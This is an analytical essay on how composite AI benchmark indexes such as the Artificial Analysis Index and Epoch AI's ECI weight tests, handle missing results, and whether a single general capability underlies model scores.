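| Lead | Test | Nominal weight | Gap on the test | Contribution to the lead | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 over Kimi K3.1 Pro (12 points) | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 31 | 3.1 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra over Kimi K3.1 Pro (11 points) | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 29 | 4.4 | 40% |
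| Kimi K3.1 Pro over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (14 points) | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | −2.5 | −0.4 | −3% |

FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science have the same nominal weight. Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for two fifths of GPT-6 Astra's lead over the Kimi model, while FrontierCode slightly reduces the Kimi model's lead over the DeepSeek model. A test's effective weight depends on which models are being compared, so a single list of effective weights can't cover every comparison.

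One can, however, calculate an average effective weight for a whole group of models. The usual measure is the test's share of the *variance* of the index, a statistic for how widely the scores are spread:

share = w × Cov(s, I) / Var(I)

I is the index value divided by 100, Var(I) is its variance, and the covariance Cov(s, I) measures how strongly the test result and the index rise and fall together. The share depends on the test's nominal weight, how widely its results vary, and how closely they follow the index.

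Suppose the results of two equally weighted tests have standard deviations of 3 and 30 percentage points. The shares are one eleventh and ten elevenths, as before, if the results are perfectly correlated, but about 1% and 99% if they are uncorrelated. A test with a small spread therefore has less influence when it measures something the other test misses, which is when one might most want it to count.

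A saturated test keeps its nominal weight in a weighted average, but it does little to separate the leading models because it adds nearly the same number of points to each. Artificial Analysis dropped one such test, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, in September 2026.

Making a test harder has the opposite effect. When Artificial Analysis cut CritPt from 70 problems to 40, it removed only problems that seven leading models had all already solved, so any differences among the seven came from the 40 that stayed. Dividing by 40 instead of 70 makes those differences 1.75 times as large, so a 10-point gap on the full test becomes 17.5 points on the hard subset. CritPt's nominal weight stayed at 10%, so its contribution to any lead among those seven models grew by the same factor.

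A possible remedy is to divide each test's results by their standard deviation before averaging them, which gives all tests the same spread. But scores would then depend on which models were in the group, so adding a few weak models could change the lead between two strong ones. Dividing would also magnify differences that are mostly noise. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a gap of 3 percentage points amounts to two tasks out of 66, and stretching it to match a 30-point gap elsewhere would give those two tasks too much influence on the index.

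Artificial Analysis keeps the original percentages. I think that's the better choice for an index of this kind, because a reader can still trace a lead back to tasks that one model completed and another didn't. But the reader can't tell from the weights in the table which tests produced the lead.

### Who should decide the percentages?

The argument for choosing weights by hand is that an index should serve a purpose, and only people can decide that purpose. Artificial Analysis wants its index to reflect the work customers use models for. In June 2026 it launched AA-Briefcase, which it said it had designed to simulate how people use models in knowledge work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That month it also changed the index's category weights to emphasize "agentic" tasks more. In these tasks, a model carries out many steps with software tools instead of just answering a question.

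Its other stated reason is to stop developers from gaming the index by training models on public questions. The company has moved weight towards private tests, from 20% of the index in the summer of 2026 to 40% and then 45% in September, and 60% in October. A purely statistical method wouldn't favour private tests by itself. If models trained on a leaked test got widely differing scores on it, the method might even rate that test as especially informative.

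Chosen weights are also easier to defend when one organisation runs all the tests. Since Artificial Analysis tests every model under the same conditions, a gap between models on a test is unlikely to come from one developer using a better setup. The same conditions can still disadvantage models that can't process images. Of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, 272 include images, and these models get only the text of those questions but are still graded on them. The 272 questions are worth up to 2.7 index points.

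The main objection to the weights is that no fact or experiment could show that coding, for example, deserves 25% rather than 20% or 35%. Artificial Analysis has changed the weights several times. The general category counted for 25% of the index in January 2026, 18% in June, 30% in September and 25% again in October, although some of this came from moving tests in and out of the category. In October it also halved the weight of GDP.pdf, from 10% to 5%. GPT-6 Astra had led Claude Fable 5.1 on that test by 7 percentage points in September, a gap worth 0.7 index points at the old weight and 0.35 at the new one. Neither weight is more correct, but a difference of 0.35 points is not trivial when the top two developers are one point apart.

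Equal category weights can still favor some skills, depending on how one draws the categories. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels each test with the skills it involves, and the same skill can appear in more than one category. Both science tests carry the "coding" label, because models solve them by writing and running code. Together with the two tests in the coding category, they make up 50% of the index. Tests labeled as agentic make up 70%. A developer that concentrates on coding agents will therefore do better than the equal category weights suggest.

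These objections don't make the index arbitrary. Someone who cares mostly about coding can look at the coding results or apply different weights to the published scores, and a model that leads on nearly every test will stay ahead under any sensible weights. The weights matter most when two models are better at different things. In September, for example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points. Astra was 7.1 percentage points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and also did better on AutomationBench-AA, while Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a scientific programming test that has since left the index. Shifting a few percentage points of weight from one pair of tests to the other could have put either model ahead.

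### Weights for particular professions

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis also introduced six indexes for particular fields, called Capability Indexes, with weights based on data about jobs. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each index weights a set of capabilities by how often they appear in the field's real-world tasks. The weights draw on a classification of work activities in the style of O*NET, an American database of what people do in different occupations.

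The table compares the weights, in percent, with those of the general AA Index.

| Test | AA Index | Finance | Strategy & Ops | Legal | Healthcare | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| AA-Omniscience: knowledge | 10 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| AA-Omniscience: non-hallucination | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
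| AutomationBench-AA | 5 | 10 | 35 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GDP.pdf | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| MLCR-AA (medical records) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Two science tests | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Two coding tests | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The coding and science tests make up half of the general index but are not used in five of the six professional ones. The professional indices give factual knowledge two and a half to three times as much weight as the general index does, and they draw the questions from the relevant field. A 10-point gap on AutomationBench-AA contributes half a point to the gap on the AA Index and 3.5 points to the gap on the Strategy & Ops Index.

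The change of weights did not affect first place when the professional indexes came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported that Claude Fable 5 led all six, but that the order below it varied considerably by field. Among open-weight models, for instance, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, led in five fields, and DeepSeek V4 Pro led in Strategy & Ops.

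Weights based on how often workers do each task have a clearer meaning, and in principle someone could check them against a survey of workers. But the most frequent tasks aren't always the most important. A doctor may write routine notes every day and face a difficult diagnosis once a week, and most patients would want the diagnosis to count for more. The weights are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that Artificial Analysis used the job data as a guide and then rounded or adjusted the results.

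Choosing which test represents each part of a job also takes judgment, and the matches are sometimes loose. The Legal Index uses HLE-Diamond, a general academic test, to represent skills such as interpreting statutes and weighing conflicting authorities. AA-Briefcase represents drafting and research in law, but also coordinating pharmacy workflows in healthcare.

Frequency-based weights are still nominal weights, so a test's effect on differences in the index also depends on how widely its results are spread. AutomationBench-AA has the largest weight in the Strategy & Ops Index, at 35%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on it and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 66.7%. That 1.8-point gap adds only 0.6 points to a lead on the index, while a 3-point gap on AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 30%, would add 0.9 points.

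## What happens when models have not taken the same tests?

Composite indices often have to rank models that share no benchmark. Suppose model A has a capability of 140 and a score only on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130. Model B has a capability of 145 and a score only on a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 150. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Under the ECI's equation, A should score 73% and B should score 38%. Averaging the available scores would put A 35 percentage points ahead, even though B is the better model.

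*Stitching* corrects for this by using models that took both benchmarks to put the benchmarks' difficulties on one scale. Then A's 73% puts it at 140, 10 points above the easy benchmark, and B's 38% puts it at 145, 5 points below the hard one. This correctly places B 5 points ahead of A.

### How the link between two benchmarks can go wrong

The correction requires knowing that the hard benchmark's difficulty is 150, which has to be estimated from *bridge models*, the models with results on both benchmarks. For example, a bridge model with a capability of 135 should score 62% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one. The 62% score gives the model's capability as 135, and the 18% score then gives the hard benchmark's difficulty as 15 points higher, or 150.

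Now suppose the bridge model scores 29% on the hard benchmark instead of 18%, perhaps because it is unusually good at that subject or because some questions were in its training data. The hard benchmark then seems to be only 9 points above the model, at 144. B's 38% still puts it 5 points below the benchmark, so B's estimated capability drops to 139. A now ranks first, though neither A's score nor B's has changed.

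An error of 11 percentage points isn't extreme, since a typical prediction in the 2025 fit missed by about 10. If both of a bridge model's scores have random errors of 10 percentage points, the estimated distance between these two benchmarks has a standard error of about 8 points with one bridge model, 3.5 with five and 1.6 with 25. Five bridge models would usually, but not always, be enough to rank A and B correctly.

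Adding bridge models helps only if their errors are independent. If the bridge models all come from a developer that concentrates on mathematics, and the hard benchmark is a mathematics test, they will do better on it than their general capability would suggest. The benchmark's estimated difficulty will then be too low, however many bridge models there are.

A bad link shifts the estimates for all models on the same side of it by about the same amount, so it mainly distorts comparisons between models on opposite sides. If a third model had also taken only the hard benchmark, the estimated distance between it and B would still be right. The risk is therefore greatest when two groups of developers have mostly taken different tests, which is also when an index would be most useful.

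Real data usually has more links than this example. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks in the 2025 fit itself, and many of the same models have results on most of them, so these five connect much of the scale. Other benchmarks have fewer models in common. When Epoch AI studied how closely benchmarks agree, it kept only a set in which every pair shared at least five models, which left fewer than 20 benchmarks.

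### Ways to deal with missing results

The table shows how several alternatives to averaging the available scores would treat models A and B if all scores matched the equation exactly.

| Method | Result for A and B | What it assumes about the missing results |
|---|---|---|
| Average the available scores | A leads by 35 percentage points | They would resemble the results we have |
| Test both models on both benchmarks | B leads by 10 percentage points | Nothing, because no results are missing |
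| Drop models with few results | Neither model gets a score | The comparison can do without the dropped models |
| Fill the gaps from similar models | B leads by about 10 percentage points | Models that score alike on shared tests score alike on the others |
| Fit an item response model to the filled cells | B leads by 5 capability points | Capability and difficulty explain which results exist, and a score's luck plays no part |

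The AA Index **tests every model on every benchmark**. A would then score 27% on the hard benchmark and average 50%, while B would score 82% on the easy one and average 60%. This requires no statistical model, but the cost grows with the number of models multiplied by the number of benchmarks. The score matrix in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had scores in only 1,324 of its 6,802 cells, so completing it would have taken almost 5,500 more evaluations.

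Many of the missing evaluations, such as running an early model on FrontierMath or a recent one on GSM8K, would have provided very little information. Artificial Analysis keeps the cost down by using only nine tests, but whenever it replaces some of them, an old model drops out of the comparison unless somebody runs it on the new tests.

**Dropping models with few results** removes the least reliable estimates. The Rosetta Stone paper tested several minimum numbers of benchmarks per model. Most capability estimates barely changed, but lower minimums produced more outliers, models whose estimated capability was much higher or lower than expected. The current ECI has a stricter rule, which requires four mid-range scores.

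Dropping a model that has too few results can distort a comparison between developers if that model is a developer's best. Suppose the leading developer's best model is at 155. A follower's newest model is at 148 but is dropped because it has results on only three benchmarks, while its previous model, at 143, has eight. The index will show a lead of 12 points when the true lead is 7. The error disappears once somebody runs a few more tests on the new model, but until then the index understates the follower's capability because testing has been slow.

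**Nearest-neighbour imputation** fills each empty cell with a guess. For A's score on the hard benchmark, the guess is the average score of the few models whose results on other benchmarks are closest to A's. If those models are good matches, the guess will be about 27%, which is what A would have scored. The method needs no equation and no estimate of difficulty.

Guessing a missing score from models of similar ability works worst for the models people care about most. A new model that is better than all the others has no equals, so the guess has to come from weaker models. Suppose a model with an ability of 160 has taken only the easy benchmark, where it scores 95%, and the nearest models have an ability of 150. They score about 50% on the hard benchmark, while the new model would have scored 73%. Using 50% would lower the new model's average across the two benchmarks by more than 11 percentage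 points and shrink any lead by the same amount.

Imputed scores can also make an index look more certain than it is, because they look the same as measured scores once the table is filled in. The table behind the four-axis model in the next section is only 6% full, so filling it in would make 94% of its entries guesses.

Epoch AI fits an item response model to only the available scores, so missing scores do not affect the result. An AI model with few scores gets a wide uncertainty interval, whereas imputation would fill in its missing scores.

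This method doesn't require results to be missing completely at random. If strong models mostly take hard tests and weak models mostly take easy ones, the equation accounts for it, as it did for A and B. But it can't account for results that are missing because of the scores themselves. Suppose a developer runs five benchmarks on a new model, and the results differ from their expected values by +8, +5, 0, −4 and −9 percentage points, which average to zero. If the developer publishes only the best three, the published scores average 4.3 percentage points too high. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, near the middle of the curve, that would add about 1.7 points to the model's estimated capability.

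### Why results aren't missing at random

The most obvious gaps are related to age, because people test new models on new benchmarks but rarely go back to run old models on them. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks released far apart in time have especially few models in common, and that the available results are subject to selection bias.

Evaluators also retire old tests. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic dropped the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym because it was saturated. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and risks.) Five weeks later, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 left out a set of automated AI research tasks because recent models had already passed the highest human baselines on many of them. Because of such decisions, a model from 2024 and one from 2026 can have very few benchmarks in common, even when the same company made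 and tested both.

Such gaps are mostly harmless for an item response model because they depend on an AI model's release date and capability, and have little to do with whether it did better or worse than expected on a particular test. They do make the scale less precise, since every comparison between an old model and a new one is indirect and relies on several links.

Gaps that differ between developers are more of a problem. The Rosetta Stone dataset focuses on highly cited models, and a little over half of its models met Epoch AI's criteria for being "notable". A model can qualify by having more than 5,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, more than a million monthly users or a state-of-the-art result. Well-known developers can meet these criteria more easily. Outside evaluators with a limited budget also have more reason to test a new flagship from OpenAI than a model from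 a smaller company. Followers' models therefore probably have fewer results, though this is inferred from how people choose what to test, not from a count.

Having fewer results makes a follower's position less certain and more dependent on whoever supplied those results, but it doesn't by itself make the follower look weaker. If most of the results come from the developer's own announcement, they may be flattering, which would make the lead over that developer look too small.

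*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* divided benchmarks released since 2024 into those on which at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score and those on which none had. It then estimated every model's capability separately from the best-covered benchmarks in each group, nine reported and ten unreported. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 points on the ECI scale.

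A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Random splits of the benchmarks produced gaps at least as large often enough to give p-values between 0.10 and 0.37. But 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a real effect of a few points. The figure is also an average over all models, so it doesn't show whether some developers gain more from favourable reporting than others. That matters for comparisons, because if every developer gained 3 points, the leads between them wouldn't change.

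The paper's other checks support the overall trend. The researchers refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, and 95% of the refits put the yearly improvement between 0.43 and 0.64 units, or about 10 to 15 ECI points. However, removing benchmarks at random doesn't reproduce the way results actually go missing.

The same is true of the simulations they used to test whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In them, each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% counted. The cutoff is realistic because people rarely run tests that are far too hard or too easy for a model, but the random selection is unrealistic. A simulation in which developers withheld their worst scores would better show how far to trust a lead.

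### How new benchmarks can exaggerate a lead

The Rosetta Stone paper says its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. It doesn't say how this would affect one developer's lead over another, but the equation suggests an answer.

Suppose the best model so far scores 2% on a new benchmark, and then a new release scores 30%. The improvement amounts to about 15 ECI points if the benchmark's slope is 0.21, but about 38 if it is 0.08. The earlier scores are all close to zero, so they provide little evidence about which slope is right. If the fitted curve is too shallow and the fitted difficulty too high, the fit will greatly overestimate the capability implied by the new release's 30%.

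The model's results on other benchmarks limit the error caused by one badly estimated benchmark. If that benchmark's estimated difficulty is 10 points too high and the model's score on it has a fifth of the weight in the model's estimate, the model's index value will be about 2 points too high. In practice, the error should usually be smaller, because the new score also helps to correct the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope, and the current ECI pulls uncertain slopes towards the typical value.

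Overestimating the difficulty of a very hard benchmark probably makes the leading developer's lead look too large. The first model to get a substantial score on such a benchmark normally comes from a leading developer. If a follower's model hasn't taken the benchmark, only the leader's model gets the extra points. If the follower's model has taken it and scored 3%, both models benefit, but the leader's benefits more because its score is closer to the middle of the curve, where results count for more.

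As more models reach the middle of the curve, the estimate of the benchmark's difficulty should fall, and so should the leader's index value. One model's published lead over another can therefore shrink months later, even if neither has taken another test.

Old benchmarks can also make the lead look larger than it is. Suppose a follower's model has a capability of 155, and most of its results come from an old benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. It should score 92%. But if 8% of the answer key is wrong, it will score only about 85%, which implies a capability of 147. The estimate for a leading model falls much less if that model has been tested mainly on newer benchmarks, where its scores are far from the maximum.

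The lead is not always exaggerated. Sometimes the follower releases its model later and is first to publish a result on a new benchmark, so it gets the extra credit. Favourable self-reporting by followers also makes the lead look smaller, as described above. When the leader has results on the newest tests and the follower doesn't, the index is more likely to exaggerate the lead, but it doesn't show by how much.

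### Anthropic's internal version of the ECI

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic started from Epoch AI's code and combined its own results with Epoch AI's public data in one table. The table had about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. The missing scores are unusual because they follow the divide between public and private tests.

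Anthropic's models have results on many internal benchmarks, while other developers' models have results on the public benchmarks but not on most of the internal ones, which Anthropic doesn't publish. According to the card, only a small number of overlapping evaluations and models connect the two parts of the table. This is the situation of models A and B on a much larger scale. If the link is off by 6 points, the models that Anthropic tested mainly on internal benchmarks will all be about 6 points too high or too low relative to other developers' models.

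For this reason, Anthropic warns that its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. It's easy to compare them by mistake because both scales put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and both had leading models slightly above 160 in September 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1 had an AECI of 162.0, and GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 161.7 in Epoch AI's table from around the same date, but the 0.3-point difference doesn't show which model is more capable.

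A weak link matters less when Anthropic uses the index for its intended purpose, checking whether its own models are improving faster than before, because an error that moves all of them together doesn't change the slope of the trend. Even so, the result depended heavily on where Anthropic divided the trend line. With the break placed at each of three models, the slope up to Claude Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier slope. In later system cards, Anthropic treated the jump as a single upward shift of the line and found no sign of further acceleration.

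The cards also show how a model's index value changes when Anthropic adds models and evaluations, because it refits the whole index each time. The table gives each model's value, its 95% interval and the number of benchmarks it is based on, from the Claude Opus 5 card in July and the Mythos 5.1 card in September.

| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not yet released | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0), 46 benchmarks |
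| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3), 40 benchmarks | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1), 64 benchmarks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), 67 benchmarks | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5), 97 benchmarks |

Claude Opus 5's value fell by 1.4 points between the July and September fits, and Claude Mythos 5's fell by 1.8. Anthropic correctly says that such shifts are well within the error bars, but they are as large as the differences between the models. Someone who compared Mythos 5.1's September value with Opus 5's July value would conclude that Anthropic had made no progress, although Mythos 5.1 is 1.3 points ahead of Opus 5 in the September fit. Values from different fits are not comparable on any index that re-estimates its whole scale.

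The newest model has the fewest benchmarks in each column, even though one company runs the internal tests and has access to every model. Claude Opus 5 gained 24 benchmarks in just over five weeks. A new model's first published value is therefore based on less evidence than the values of the models it is meant to beat.

The intervals widened even with the extra benchmarks, from 9.3 points to 9.8 for Opus 5 and from 8.1 to 9.2 for Mythos 5. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so the intervals mainly measure how much the result depends on which benchmarks are in the table. Adding results for one model doesn't remove that dependence. The method also can't reveal an error that most of the refits share, such as a poor link between the public and internal tests.

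Part of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard tests. When Anthropic fitted the index for Claude Mythos Preview, most of the benchmarks were below the model's level of capability, so most of its scores fell near the flat top of the curve, where scores rise little as capability increases. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty and acknowledged that a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

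### Leaving gaps on purpose

Gaps in the data do much less harm when the tester plans them. Even if a benchmark has thousands of questions, we can estimate a model's score without having it answer all of them. Question-level item response methods use the same kind of equation as the ECI, but they give every question its own difficulty and slope.

The tester first estimates each question's difficulty and slope from the right and wrong answers of earlier models that have answered every question. A new model then answers only a small selection of the questions. The tester estimates the model's ability from those answers, uses it to calculate the model's chance of getting each remaining question right, and averages the real and predicted results to estimate its score on the full benchmark. The missing answers cause no selection bias, because the tester decided which questions to skip without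 knowing how the model would do on them.

Among questions with the same slope, the information a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly therefore gives about as much information as five questions that it has a 95% chance of answering correctly. *Adaptive testing* uses this by re-estimating the model's ability after each answer and choosing the next question to match that estimate. The choice of question then depends on the model's earlier answers, but the tester has those answers on record, so the statistical model can take them into account.

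An early and influential example is *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues. They picked 100 questions to stand in for the roughly 14,000 in MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and estimated models' full scores with an average error of about 2 percentage points. For a model that gets 70% of the questions right, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and it would take about 330 to reduce the error to 2.

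In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), Peiyu Li and colleagues chose questions one at a time and cut the number needed by up to about 90%. Estimating the difficulty of new questions is expensive because many models usually have to answer them first, so Sang Truong and colleagues trained a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025). In *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), Hongli Zhou and colleagues used item response theory to examine benchmarks and found that many had weaknesses as measuring instruments.

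These savings are largest when a new model resembles the ones that set the difficulties. If it is much stronger than all of them, it may answer nearly every selected question correctly, which makes the estimate imprecise, like any score near 100%. It may also correctly answer some questions that earlier models often got wrong for reasons unrelated to general ability, such as a tendency to avoid long arithmetic.

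A benchmark-level index like the ECI can't use these methods directly, because its data includes a model's overall score on a benchmark, such as 62%, but not which questions the model got right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests collecting question-level results as a next step.

Epoch AI cannot choose most of the gaps in its data, because it relies largely on results that others have produced. Even if it could, it would have only about 40 benchmarks to choose from, while a test like MMLU has thousands of questions. Many newer benchmarks also consist of a few dozen long tasks instead of thousands of short questions, so there are fewer tasks to leave out.

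The question-level methods could still help indirectly, by making it cheaper to fill the most useful empty cells. An evaluator could run older models and followers' models on a carefully chosen subset of a new benchmark's questions, estimate their full scores, and enter those estimates in the index with their extra uncertainty. Even a few dozen such results would give the new benchmark more bridge models. The best candidates would be models likely to score between about 20% and 80%, because scores close to zero would leave the benchmark's difficulty almost as uncertain as before.

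## Is there a single general capability for an index to measure?

The ECI's equation gives each model one capability value, so it assumes that a model that is better than another at mathematics should also be better at coding, understanding images and everything else in the pool, apart from chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that this isn't literally true. It uses one number because that was the simplest option, and to see whether the results would still be informative.

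Calculating the AA Index does not require assuming that there is a single general capability. Anyone can average nine test results, even unrelated ones, just as a price index averages the prices of bread and petrol. But a reader who takes a lead on the AA Index to mean that a developer's model is more capable in general, including at tasks outside the nine tests, is making that assumption.

### How far benchmarks agree

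If models have a general capability, different benchmarks should rank them in much the same order. A *rank correlation* measures this agreement, ranging from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for reversed ones. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks (15 by another count in the same analysis) and found a median of 0.73. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks.

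Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category (agreement about 80% of the time) and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories (about 75%). A model's rank on one coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

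The fit of the ECI's equation also suggests that one number accounts for much of the difference between models' benchmark scores. In the Rosetta Stone paper, the equation's predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation between models (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an R² of 0.81 leaves a typical error of about 9 points. However, the equation was fitted to the same scores it predicted, so its predictions of new scores would probably be somewhat worse.

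### Principal component analysis

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) is a way to look for a general dimension without assuming the ECI's equation. A chart can plot each model's mathematics score against its coding score. If the two scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. PCA finds the line along which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that line is its *first component*, a weighted sum of its two scores. Its second component is its position along a line at right angles to that one. With 30 benchmarks the chart has 30 dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

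The usual measure of a component's importance is its share of the variance. If k benchmarks have equal spreads and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 30 unrelated benchmarks, each component would account for about 3% of the variance. If every pair had a correlation of 0.73, the first component would account for about 74%.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied PCA to the data behind the ECI and found that the first component explained about half of the variance. The twelve benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, and covered tasks from science questions to game-playing and computer-aided design. A model that scores well on this component therefore tends to do well on nearly everything.

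Half is a stronger result for a general capability than it may sound, because some of the other half is noise. To estimate how much, Burnham used *parallel analysis*, which compares each component with those from random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. One reason for caution is that he had to fill the gaps in the table with the scores of similar models, which can make models look more alike than they are.

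### Models released at the same time

Scores on different AI benchmarks can correlate simply because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age. Within one school class, foot size barely predicts reading ability.

This effect can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose two benchmarks have nothing in common except that scores on both rise over time. If differences in release date spread the models' scores twice as widely as everything else does, the correlation between the benchmarks will be 0.8 across all the models, but zero among models released on the same day.

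Epoch AI acknowledges the problem, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its data for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any other test would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

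Comparisons between developers usually involve models released within a few months of each other, so they depend on how well benchmarks agree after the effect of time is removed. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models. Nineteen of them had results on all five benchmarks in his main analysis, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. When he fitted a straight-line time trend to each benchmark and kept only each model's distance above or below it, the first component's share fell to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated.

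Krakauer also argues that the general factor is getting weaker. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the decline to developers specialising. But the first period is more than twice as long as the second, so it includes more of the time trend. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ and made noise more important. Seven models in each period are too few to separate these explanations.

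The best evidence on recent models comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. It included only the 96 entries with results on all twelve benchmarks, so there were no missing scores to fill in. Some entries are the same model at different effort settings. The first component explained 79% of the variance.

Zhu then used *factor analysis*, a relative of PCA that analyses only the variance the benchmarks share. When he extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and for 59.6% after he removed the effect of release date. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to +33 percentage points, so release date may account for a large part of the general factor or for none of it. Even after the adjustment, parallel analysis supported only one factor.

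So models of similar age still seem to differ along a general dimension, though it is probably weaker than the raw correlations suggest. Adjusting for release date also removes some real progress, because newer models use better training methods and data. The adjusted figure is therefore a poor measure of how general AI progress has been over the years, but a better guide for comparing current rivals.

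### Claudiness and other departures from one number

Burnham's borderline second component had high positive weights on benchmarks in which a model carries out long tasks with software. These include The Agent Company (office work), OSWorld and OSUniverse (operating a computer through its screen) and the Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a video game). The component had negative weights on VideoMME and VPCT, which test understanding of videos and physical scenes, and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

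The five models with the highest values on the component were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. Burnham calls the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on agentic coding.

The prediction errors in the Rosetta Stone paper show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things. This evidence isn't independent of Burnham's result, because both analyses use essentially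 the same data.

The first component's weights are nearly all positive, so a second component at right angles to it has to include negative weights. The negative weights on mathematics mean only that Claude models were weaker at it than one would expect from their overall level, so a model with a high Claudiness value isn't necessarily bad at mathematics.

Krakauer seems to overlook a similar effect. After removing the first component from his five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in his first component, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. This alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, whether or not developers face any trade-off.

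A more practical test for further dimensions is whether they improve predictions. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, a simple average of the other results accounted for 77% of the variation between models, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, and predictions also improved for seven of the other eight benchmarks. Linear methods, which gave the best predictions overall, did better with three factors, but methods based on decision trees did better with the single average.

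### Four abilities instead of one

An extension of the ECI from the late summer of 2026 replaces the single capability with four. Its equation is a multidimensional item response model, which can be written as

expected score = g + (1 − g) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ (theta) is one of the model's abilities, each a is how much that ability matters on the benchmark, d sets the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score a model would get by guessing. Because the equation adds the abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a model needs all the abilities at once, but they couldn't get a stable solution.

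They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (abstract and visual puzzles) |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, GPQA and FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro (long practical tasks) |
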